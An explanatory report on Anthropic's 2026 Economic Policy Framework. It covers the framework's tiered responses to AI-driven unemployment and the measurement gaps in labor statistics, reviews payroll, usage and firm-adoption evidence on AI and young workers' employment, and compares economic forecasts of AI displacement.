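# Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework: Its Proposals on AI Job Displacement, Sharing the Gains and the Safety Net

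## What the framework is and what it proposes

The Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026) sets out how the US government should respond if artificial intelligence takes over people's paid work. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, published the 14-page document on June 10, 2026. Most of the proposals fall into three tiers based on the national unemployment rate: about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. At 5%, the government would mainly prepare, for example by opening investment accounts for workers. At 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits. Above historical peaks, it would have to replace the income of a large share of the workforce, and Anthropic says it is less certain how to do this.

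Two other texts came out with the economic framework. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes government oversight of the most powerful AI models. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Independent evaluators would review the results, and the government would gain some power to block or deter a dangerous release. Unemployment is not one of the four dangers, so the government could not use this power to hold back a model because it would put people out of work. Any slowing for the sake of jobs has to come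 from the economic framework.

The other companion is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He covers five areas of policy, from public safety to geopolitics, and explains the reasoning behind the economic proposals in the part on macroeconomics and tax. Anthropic also pledged $350 million for policy research and a fellowship program.

The subject was already in the news. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published its own goals for "widely shared" gains two days earlier, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public fund that would hold stock in AI companies. On the day of publication, President Trump said he would soon talk to AI executives about "giving back" to the public. Anthropic added to this debate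 a plan that ties specific measures to different levels of unemployment.

### The premise and the values

Debates about taxes and welfare usually assume that growth is fragile and that redistribution reduces it. Amodei thinks this has generally been right but that powerful AI may change it. If AI can do most cognitive tasks far better than people, science, engineering and business operations will all speed up, and output will grow fast. AI would also become a general substitute for human labor. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers could move to others, but AI would compete for those too. The economy could then grow quickly while many people lose their earnings, a combination Amodei calls "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", and the hard problem would be sharing the output rather than producing it.

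All of this is conditional. On its first page, the framework cites economists' models that range from modest productivity growth (Acemoglu, 2024) to a doubling of output while wages collapse (Korinek and Suh, 2024), and Anthropic does not pick one. Some proposals depend more than others on the premise that growth and joblessness will rise at the same time. Longer unemployment benefits would also make sense in an ordinary recession, when output and jobs fall together, but the new taxes and transfers of the third tier make much less sense without that premise.

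Anthropic also states the values behind the proposals. The company writes that it does not seek displacement and is working to prevent or minimize it, but that some may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology. It considers financial support necessary but not sufficient, because "there is dignity in work". The framework still concentrates on money because Anthropic considers that the more tractable problem. In his essay, Amodei calls the need for meaning, purpose and agency "ultimately more important" than the economic need. He writes that policy cannot supply meaning directly, but can slow job losses and support people while society works out the question of meaning.

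Anthropic adds that people are more than their jobs and that AI may lead to a society in which they work far less. This is in tension with the wish to keep everyone in work. The order of the tiers is in effect a compromise between the two, starting with help finding and keeping a job and ending with a universal income that has no link to work.

### How the US counts unemployment and insures against it

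Since the tiers follow the unemployment rate, it helps to know what that rate counts. Each month government interviewers contact about 60,000 households and ask what each member aged 16 or over did during one particular week, a procedure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. Anyone who did any paid work that week is employed, even if it was a few hours from someone who wants a full-time job. A person is unemployed only if he or she has no job, has actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start work. (People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count as unemployed without searching.) Everyone else is outside the labor force, including retirees, many students, and people who want a job but have given up looking. Two ratios follow:

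- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)
- labor force participation rate = (employed + unemployed) ÷ civilian population aged 16 and over, leaving out people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes

If 95 people have jobs and 5 are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 5%. If one of the five gives up, the rate falls to 4 out of 99, or about 4%, though nobody has found work. Retraining can have the same effect because the Bureau does not count attending a training course as active job search. A displaced worker who studies full time and applies for no jobs drops out of the unemployment count.

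In November 2026, the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% even though employers shed 6,000 jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the fall to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. Participation slipped to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). None of this is evidence of displacement by AI. The economist Dean Baker, whom Xinhua quoted, pointed to near-zero net immigration, which means average growth of 47,000 jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

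Unemployment insurance (UI), which pays laid-off workers part of their former wage for a limited time, is separate from the count of unemployed people. Many jobless people never qualify for it, and others have used up their benefits. Each state runs its own program within federal guidelines, and state law determines who qualifies, how much they receive and for how long, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Topics*. In most states, a tax on employers is the only source of funding for benefits. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks and replace about half of the former wage, up to a maximum, according to *Unemployment Insurance*, an overview by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group. Just before the pandemic, the average weekly benefit ranged from $215 in Mississippi to $550 in Massachusetts.

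Regular unemployment insurance normally leaves out the self-employed, people seeking part-time work and people without a long enough work history. The last group includes graduates who cannot find a first job. That gap matters because the early US evidence Anthropic cites points to weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### The proposals, tier by tier

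The table lists each proposal at the level where Anthropic introduces it. The first three rows are what the company calls foundations, which it wants in any scenario.

| Level | Proposal | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Any scenario | Better measurement | More money for statistical agencies, surveys about AI, reporting duties for AI developers and other firms |
| Any scenario | A government unit on AI's effects | A small staff that follows AI sector by sector and flags when to act |
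| Any scenario | Modern benefit systems | Faster UI claims, quick changes to benefit levels, fraud checks across states |
| Tier 1 (about 5%) | Capital accounts | Investment accounts, in time for all working-age adults, that could also hold shares in AI companies |
| Tier 1 | Wage insurance | A temporary, capped top-up for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs |
| Tier 1 | Licensing reform | Federal money for states that make licensed occupations easier to enter |
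| Tier 1 | Retention tax credits | Multi-year tax reductions for firms that move workers into new roles when they adopt AI |
| Tier 1 | Training grants | Programs with links to employers, in fields with strong demand |
| Tier 1 | Job matching | AI-powered job platforms and digital records of skills |
| Tier 2 (about 10%) | Longer UI | Extensions that start automatically and uniformly across states |
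| Tier 2 | Sector-specific support | Income support, retraining, and job search and relocation help in hard-hit industries |
| Tier 2 | Basic needs relief | Monthly payments to people whose UI has run out and to new entrants who cannot find work |
| Tier 2 | Control of the pace of displacement | Regulations and incentives that apply to all firms alike |
| Tier 3 (above historical peaks) | Larger versions of earlier supports | Still longer UI, more generous wage insurance, wider basic needs relief, benefits that converge on a common floor |
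| Tier 3 | Human-facing work | Public investment in fields with staff shortages, such as teaching and health care |
| Tier 3, candidates only | New revenue | A higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes, levies on AI use, "digital dividends" from taxes on the digital sector |
| Tier 3, candidates only | New transfers | Universal basic income, AI sovereign wealth funds, part-ownership of AI companies for workers, much larger capital accounts |

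Anthropic is less committed to the measures in the last two rows than to the rest. It presents the measures in the first two tiers as the ones it currently finds most promising. On new taxes and transfers for Tier 3, it writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" but names mechanisms that may become necessary and that it wants to study. It is more supportive of the other Tier 3 measures. It says the government "should consider" automatic UI extensions, and it calls in a heading for substantially more public investment in human-facing work. Amodei goes somewhat further, writing that long-term income support will likely be necessary if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. Taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) could pay for it.

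The headline over Huamani's report therefore overstated Anthropic's position. The company listed levies on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), as a possibility and said it was ready to pay its fair share, but it did not propose a tax on itself. Most of the measures it does recommend cost public money, and the general taxes that might cover them are reserved for the third tier. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on AI economics, concluded that "it all comes down to the government's checkbook". That is a little harsh, since Anthropic suggests AI company shares as one source for the capital accounts and cites US evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself, but it is about right for the rest of the first two tiers.

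The option of controlling the pace of displacement appears in the framework's introduction, not in its list of Tier 2 measures. Anthropic would support it if disruption outpaced the economy's ability to adapt, but only if it applied to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

Tier 3 is defined by unemployment "exceeding historical peaks," without a number. US unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020 and nearly 25% in the Great Depression, according to PBS's *Jobless rate spikes to 14.7 percent, highest since Great Depression* (2020). The phrase most naturally refers to the higher figure, and Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* interpreted it that way. On that reading, the second and third tiers are about 15 percentage points apart.

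### Temporary or lasting, stability or adaptability

Anthropic sorts disruption by duration as well as severity. In a temporary shock, many people lose work but the labor market recovers, so the government can withdraw its support as jobs return. In an enduring restructuring, the demand for human labor settles at a much lower level. Support that expires after a year or two would run out while jobs were still scarce, so more permanent arrangements have to replace it.

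Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a short shock could make a lasting restructuring worse, because they reinforce the link between income and employment when society may need to loosen it. The company expects to withdraw some of its Tier 1 and Tier 2 tools if the economy moves toward Tier 3. It promises to flag these measures but marks none for removal in its Tier 1 entries. It would make wage insurance more generous in Tier 3, even though wage insurance seems an obvious candidate for withdrawal because it pays only people who have found another job.

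Another difficulty is that the tiers measure how severe unemployment is, but not how long it will last. Unemployment reached an extreme 14.7% in April 2020, and the labor market recovered. A restructuring could instead begin with unemployment at 6% and push it up slowly for a decade. Anthropic puts temporary support in Tier 2 and lasting support in Tier 3, which in effect assumes that the worst disruption will also last the longest. That may be true of AI, though it was not true of the pandemic.

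The framework also distinguishes measures for stability from measures for adaptability. Stability measures maintain people's incomes, so that a wave of layoffs does not reduce spending and lead to more layoffs. Adaptability measures help workers move into more durable jobs, or slow displacement to give them time to move. UI serves both purposes, because it sustains spending while the worker looks for a job that fits. Training grants mostly serve adaptability, and a basic income mostly serves stability. As disruption deepens, Anthropic would shift the emphasis from adaptability toward income support, because it thinks retraining and job matching may no longer restore full employment once AI can do most of the work that people would retrain for.

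### What changed since October 2025

Eight months earlier, Anthropic had published *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a list of nine ideas, most of them from outside researchers. Anthropic warns that the ideas do not necessarily represent its own positions. The paper sorts them into three scenarios, which it describes without giving unemployment rates.

Six of the nine October proposals reappear in some form in the June version. The October proposal for training grants came from the think tank American Compass, which suggested paying employers $10,000 a year to create trainee positions. The October tax incentive would have let firms deduct the full cost of training at once, as they already can with the cost of AI systems; the June version rewards firms for keeping and redeploying people. The sector-specific support in Tier 2 closely resembles an October proposal to adapt Trade Adjustment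 Assistance, a federal program for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition. Sovereign wealth funds, consumption taxes and taxes on tokens or computing power are all Tier 3 candidates. Anthropic had listed the token and computing taxes under its middle scenario in October, so their placement in Tier 3 is a step back.

The framework omits three ideas from the October list. Two came from the tax scholar David Gamage, who suggested closing corporate tax loopholes and putting a low-rate tax on business wealth. The third was faster permits for data centers and power lines, the only item on that list that Anthropic described as its own long-standing position. Its absence is unsurprising in a document about displaced workers.

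The June framework adds more to the October list than it cuts. Capital accounts, wage insurance, licensing reform, job matching, UI extensions, basic needs relief and universal basic income are all new, and so is the support for controlling the pace of displacement. The October list had no general cash support for people out of work. Four of its nine ideas were ways to raise revenue, whereas in June Anthropic names several as candidates but recommends none. Over those eight months, the company became much more definite about whom the government should pay but, if anything, less so about how to raise the money.

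### The limits Anthropic sets

The proposals concern the United States because, Anthropic says, the company has its headquarters there and Americans use Claude more than people in any other country do. Anthropic intends the principles to apply everywhere but accepts that the right mix of policies depends on a country's labor law and social contract. Much of the detail would not apply in many other countries. Extending unemployment insurance, for example, requires a country to have it already, and Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization figure that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection.

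The framework also has a technical limit, because Anthropic calibrated its recommendations to the range of AI capabilities that existed in June 2026 or would arrive within roughly a year, by about mid-2027. The effects of those capabilities may come later, since firms may take years to adopt tools that already exist. This limit fits the first two tiers well and the third badly. Amodei writes in the companion essay that if current trends hold for only "a year or two longer", the likely result is AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By that forecast, the general substitute for human labor on which the whole premise rests would arrive around mid-2027 or soon after. Amodei also says that Congress can take several years to act. On the web page that introduces the proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic concedes that AI may make some of them inadequate before anyone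 can put them into effect.

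## Measuring whether AI is displacing workers

The unemployment rate sets the framework's tiers, but it doesn't distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession. Anthropic therefore wants better measurement before anything else, through bigger budgets for statistics, surveys about AI, reporting requirements and a government unit to interpret the results.

For now, most of the evidence comes from private companies' records. It points to weaker hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but nobody has traced a rise in overall unemployment to AI. Economists disagree about how much of the weaker hiring AI has caused.

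### What the government does not yet know

The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate is large enough for a national figure but too small to track groups such as customer service workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tried to repeat their analysis of payroll records with this survey, but the results for small groups were mostly random noise. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey is much larger but comes out only once a year, so in August 2026 they had to use the 2024 edition. Ideally, they would have frequent records of every job in the country, with the worker's age and occupation. More money for the agencies could at least pay for bigger samples and faster publication.

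Even the share of US firms that use AI is uncertain. The Census Bureau's biweekly business survey put it at 17 to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives put it at about 78% in November 2025. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) compares these estimates and explains that the surveys count different things. The Census figure, for example, gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. The Bureau also changed the wording of its question in November 2025. A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish a firm with a few chatbot subscriptions from one that runs its customer service on AI. Anthropic wants surveys to record how intensively firms use AI and how productive workers are at different levels of adoption.

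The reporting duties would fill another gap, because AI developers can see which tasks customers give to their models and employers know whom they hired and dismissed, but neither has to tell the government. The closest bill in Congress is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025. Every quarter, employers would report the number of people laid off because AI took over their work, people hired because of AI, vacancies left open because of AI, and workers retrained, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). According to the legal blog Workplace Privacy Report, only publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have to report at first, though a later regulation could add certain private companies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results.

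The count of unfilled vacancies may be the most useful item, because the payroll evidence points to less hiring rather than more layoffs. It would also be the hardest to report honestly, since employers would have to say why they left a job unfilled. As these two summaries describe it, the bill would not require AI developers to report anything about how their customers use the models.

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research organization GovAI, counted six bills on the subject in the year to March 15, 2026, and identified two priorities among them, better data and support for training. None of the six appears to have become law by December 2026. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. On July 29, the labor economist Palagashvili (2026) testified to a Senate subcommittee about "measurement gaps" in *AI and the American Workforce*.

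The government unit has attracted less attention, and GovAI does not list it among its priorities. Anthropic compares it to the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created for the transition after the Second World War. The staff would track AI sector by sector and test whether institutions such as the unemployment insurance system could absorb a shock. They would collect little data of their own and would be useful mainly for judging studies that disagree, of which there are already many.

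### Payroll records

The best-known US evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model could in principle take over or speed up, and divided the ranking into five groups.

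Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%, so the gap has widened. Older workers show no comparable gap.

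Nearly half of the 19% divergence comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they see no widespread displacement.

They also found that the young workers' jobs disappeared through slower hiring. Workers were leaving or losing jobs less often than before, and for young people the rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The people affected are therefore mostly those who were never hired, and they do not appear in any count of layoffs. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

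ADP's sample leans toward large firms, but data from the payroll provider Gusto suggest a similar pattern in small ones. Accounting Today's *AI connected to slightly more hiring, but growth favors older workers* reports that small-business employment grew 9.6% from January 2023 to November 2025, but only 3.4% in occupations highly exposed to AI. The number of workers aged 22 to 28 in those occupations fell.

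### Records of what people do with Claude

What AI could do may differ a good deal from what people use it for. The Anthropic Economic Index tracks actual use. Anthropic matches Claude conversations to the tasks in O*NET, a Labor Department catalog of what people do in about 800 occupations. Claude classifies the conversations as automation, in which the model does the task, or augmentation, in which it helps a person do it. The March 2025 release covered only the consumer app, but later releases add traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software.

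Because the index contains no employment data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined it with the ADP records. They included automation, augmentation and total use in one regression. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose share of automation was one standard deviation above the average. The association weakened steadily with age. Augmentation was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This pattern is their most direct evidence that AI is part of the cause, since there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt young people only where AI does the work itself. But the usage data come from one company's customers, and the divergence began well before the index's first release.

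Anthropic's economists have used the index to build a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could at least double the speed of the work and people already use Claude for it on the job. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. An occupation's exposure is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. If automated tasks fill 30% of the working day and augmented tasks 20%, the occupation's exposure is 30% + ½ × 20% = 40%. Computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75%, while about 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Actual use is far below what is possible. Kharazian and colleagues note that in computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks are theoretically feasible for AI, but only 33% show meaningful use.

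The economists used the government's household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers whose exposure score is zero. The two rates have moved almost together since late 2022. They estimate that the method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would detect a white-collar recession but could miss displacement that begins slowly. They did find a drop of about 14% in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations, though the result was barely statistically significant. They found no such drop among older workers.

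The two findings are compatible. A graduate looking for a first job has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and one who returns to college instead of looking for work isn't counted as unemployed. Windfall Trust therefore argues that hiring and labor force participation may be better signals of disruption than unemployment, which would rise late and understate the number of people affected.

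### Firms that buy AI

Two firms with the same mix of occupations can use very different amounts of AI, and a ranking of occupations doesn't capture that difference. Kharazian and colleagues, who work at the payments company Ramp and the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, measured firms' AI spending instead. They linked Ramp's records of what 21,559 US firms paid to AI vendors with Revelio's employment histories, which come from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The top third of adopters by spending per employee averaged about $34 per employee a month, and the rest averaged about $3.

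The researchers compared each adopter with firms in the same spending class that adopted later. Over the two years after adoption, the heavy spenders' headcount was 10.2% higher than expected from the comparison, and their entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Neither figure changed significantly at the light spenders, though the entry-level share of their staff fell by half a percentage point. The heavy spenders' gains grew from about 2% after three months to about 32% after eighteen.

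These firms were already growing faster before they adopted AI, with median growth of 8.9% in the year before adoption, against 1.6% at firms that never adopted. Comparing them with later adopters partly addresses this problem, but the heavy spenders still differed significantly from their comparison group in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption. Windfall Trust reported that Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard objected that the evidence cannot distinguish "AI leads to hiring" from growing firms buying AI along with much else. Windfall Trust added that adopters might be taking market share from rivals, in which case their growth would not raise total employment.

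The objection is persuasive. The average heavy spender had 27 employees, so its AI bill was roughly $900 a month. It is hard to believe that this much AI made a firm a third larger in a year and a half, even though AI can be worth more than it costs. The study does show that heavy use of AI and junior hiring can go together, at least in small, fast-growing technology firms.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) had already studied adopting firms in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using a different definition of adoption. They used résumés and job postings covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to integrate AI into its operations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the result as evidence that fewer people are entering junior jobs. So whether the effect at adopting firms is positive or negative seems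 to depend on which firms count as adopters.

The evidence of substitution is clearer in freelance work. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar they had spent on online contract labor with about three cents of spending on AI. He warns that this does not show a fall in total employment, because AI may also create demand for other workers. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a note by Liu and Webber (2026) for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found no reduction in total job postings at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI. They did not examine particular occupations, so their results would not show whether an employer had replaced openings for junior analysts with openings for senior ones.

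### Why the cause is hard to establish

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Remote work spread in the same years and may have made firms less willing to train beginners. The pandemic also disrupted the schooling of people about to graduate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adding controls when they compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. The figures below are for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that ADP had served since 2018.

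| Control added | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth relative to the least, Nov. 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 (weakly significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, although the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected the production of goods. Controlling for education halves it, from about 18 points to about 9. If something unrelated to AI has hurt the market for graduates, the lower figure is closer to the truth. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two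 estimates as the ends of a range.

The exposed occupations had also diverged from the least exposed before ChatGPT was released. They gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed in the first months of the pandemic, and have since lost about 30. About 13 of those 30 points only reversed the pandemic gain, while the other 17 left the exposed occupations below their earlier relative position. The decline continued after interest rates had peaked, by which time a temporary distortion would probably have faded.

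A general slowdown in hiring is harder to rule out. Since 2022, US employers have hired and dismissed fewer people, which hurts those who need a first job more than those who already have one. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so new workers enter them at 22 or later, the ages with the largest gap. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which weighs against this explanation.

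National data show a smaller effect. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health care and public administration. A revision of the Census Bureau's population weights explains only some of the difference, which is a reason not to apply the 19% to the whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also concede in their summary of the August revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

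Employers' stated reasons for job cuts don't establish whether AI caused them. Companies attributed 87,714 announced job cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, or 22% of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (reported in Ellison, 2026). But a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, and one worried about its reputation may prefer not to mention AI. Unemployment claims are harder to distort in this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study of these claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. This finding is an exception to the general pattern, and other states have the records needed to check it.

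### Anthropic's economists and its chief executive

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published a synthesis of 18 months of the company's research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that McCrory had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was about one opening for every unemployed worker, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was near its highest in decades. Workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had not fared worse on unemployment than other workers. McCrory pointed out that there was no occupation in the O*NET catalog for which Claude handled every task, and he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. But he acknowledged weaker hiring of young workers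 in jobs exposed to AI.

Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In June 2026, the month of the framework, he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The two men are describing different periods, and the longest version of Amodei's forecast runs until 2030. The one-year version has already proved wrong. Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) reported that employers cut 23,000 jobs in July, but unemployment in November was only 4.0%.

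McCrory's view of the present is better supported. But his main test, unemployment by previous occupation, leaves out people who have never had a job, so it is weakest for the group where the other evidence is strongest. These figures also don't show what more capable models will do. Because both the reassurance and the warning come from a company that sells the technology, there is good reason for someone else to measure the effects.

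### What a monitoring system would have to report, and how soon

Measurement should start with hiring and departures by age and occupation, where the change has appeared. The figures would need to cover the whole country, include people entering the labor market, and record whether those who are not hired find other work, return to education or stop looking. Pay data should include bonuses and hours, because an employer can respond to AI by cutting either.

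The system would also have to record when each firm adopted AI, how much it uses and whether the AI does tasks by itself or assists people. If these records were linked to the firm's employment for several years before adoption, researchers could check whether it was already growing or shrinking. AI developers could supply the usage data and employers the adoption dates, and a statistical agency could combine them under its confidentiality rules. Researchers would then depend much less on managers' estimates of how many layoffs AI caused.

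Hiring data could realistically be published monthly, with a lag of about two months, because Stanford and ADP already do this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the payroll results every month. In late June 2026, Fortune (2026) used it to report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was shrinking by 3.8% a year as of April, while employment of all workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by only 0.2%. For adoption, quarterly figures would probably be enough, and the Hawley and Warner bill uses the same interval. Annual surveys are too slow to give warning, but they are still needed to check that the faster sources represent the country.

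## Deciding how severe the disruption is and when to act

To decide when to extend benefits or slow the adoption of AI, a government needs both better statistics and a rule that links them to these measures. Anthropic's rule relies mostly on the unemployment rate, which works reasonably well for a sudden wave of layoffs but much less well if displacement takes the form of lower pay, fewer job openings or people giving up looking for work. The economic model that Anthropic published three months after the framework includes such cases.

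### How much displacement to prepare for

The most cautious forecast that Anthropic cites comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would profitably affect about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of only about 0.7% over the decade. A small gain can still hurt workers, because companies may replace a person with a machine that is only slightly cheaper. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in mid-2026, Acemoglu said he expected net job losses below "two to four percent" within five years. He expects bigger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers rather than complements them.

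Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examined the other extreme in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. In their model, machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time. This automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the tasks that remain, while new capital raises wages by making each worker more productive, so wages depend on which effect is stronger. Wages can rise forever if machines can never do some tasks, but they collapse if machines can eventually do them all, even though output keeps growing.

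Korinek has since joined Anthropic, on leave from the University of Virginia, and worked on the model behind its scenario explorer, an online tool released in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of employment) and all others. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers. Pay in these occupations falls, but too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. Demand for other workers rises, but a laid-off accountant needs time to become an electrician, so unemployment goes up while people try to switch. The model has three scenarios, and the economists don't assign probabilities to them.

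| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, same comparison | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
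| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the page that presents the tool. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft saw this scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll argues that such growth would require, among other things, unusually fast adoption and enough demand to absorb the extra output.

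Demand is the model's most important omission. As Nolan explains, the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. But people who lose their jobs spend less, which leads other firms to lay off workers too. Leaving this out probably makes the 11.9% too low, although the model also leaves out demand from building data centers, which pushes the figure the other way. The omission also means Anthropic can't use its own model to test whether income support sustains spending, which is part of why it wants that support.

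Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace many workers, but only temporarily. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads its global economics team, forecasts that AI will raise productivity by 15% once firms have fully adopted it. Each 1% gain in productivity has tended to raise the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over two years, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact*. Briggs uses this relation to estimate that about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, will have to find new jobs over ten years. He expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year. US employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million, so creating jobs 5% faster would add 1.5 million a year, enough to absorb the 15 million over the decade.

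This reassurance depends on the job losses being spread over ten years. Goldman Sachs had earlier forecast that displacing 6–7% of workers would raise unemployment by 0.6 percentage points over a decade, but Briggs warned that the effects would be much larger if the losses came early. If 15 million people lost their jobs within three years, the losses would average 5 million a year.

In May 2025, Amodei forecast unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years, which is more severe than nearly all of these. Even the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists ends with unemployment near the bottom of his range. In June 2026, he added that the job losses might be lasting, which neither Goldman Sachs nor the Anthropic model predicts.

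Economists who disagree this widely can still agree that governments should prepare. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter on July 13, 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) summarizes it as a call for research and for new policies and institutions. Korinek helped organize the letter, and Acemoglu signed it. Korinek argued that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". If he is right, governments should agree on the rules for acting before they know which forecast is correct.

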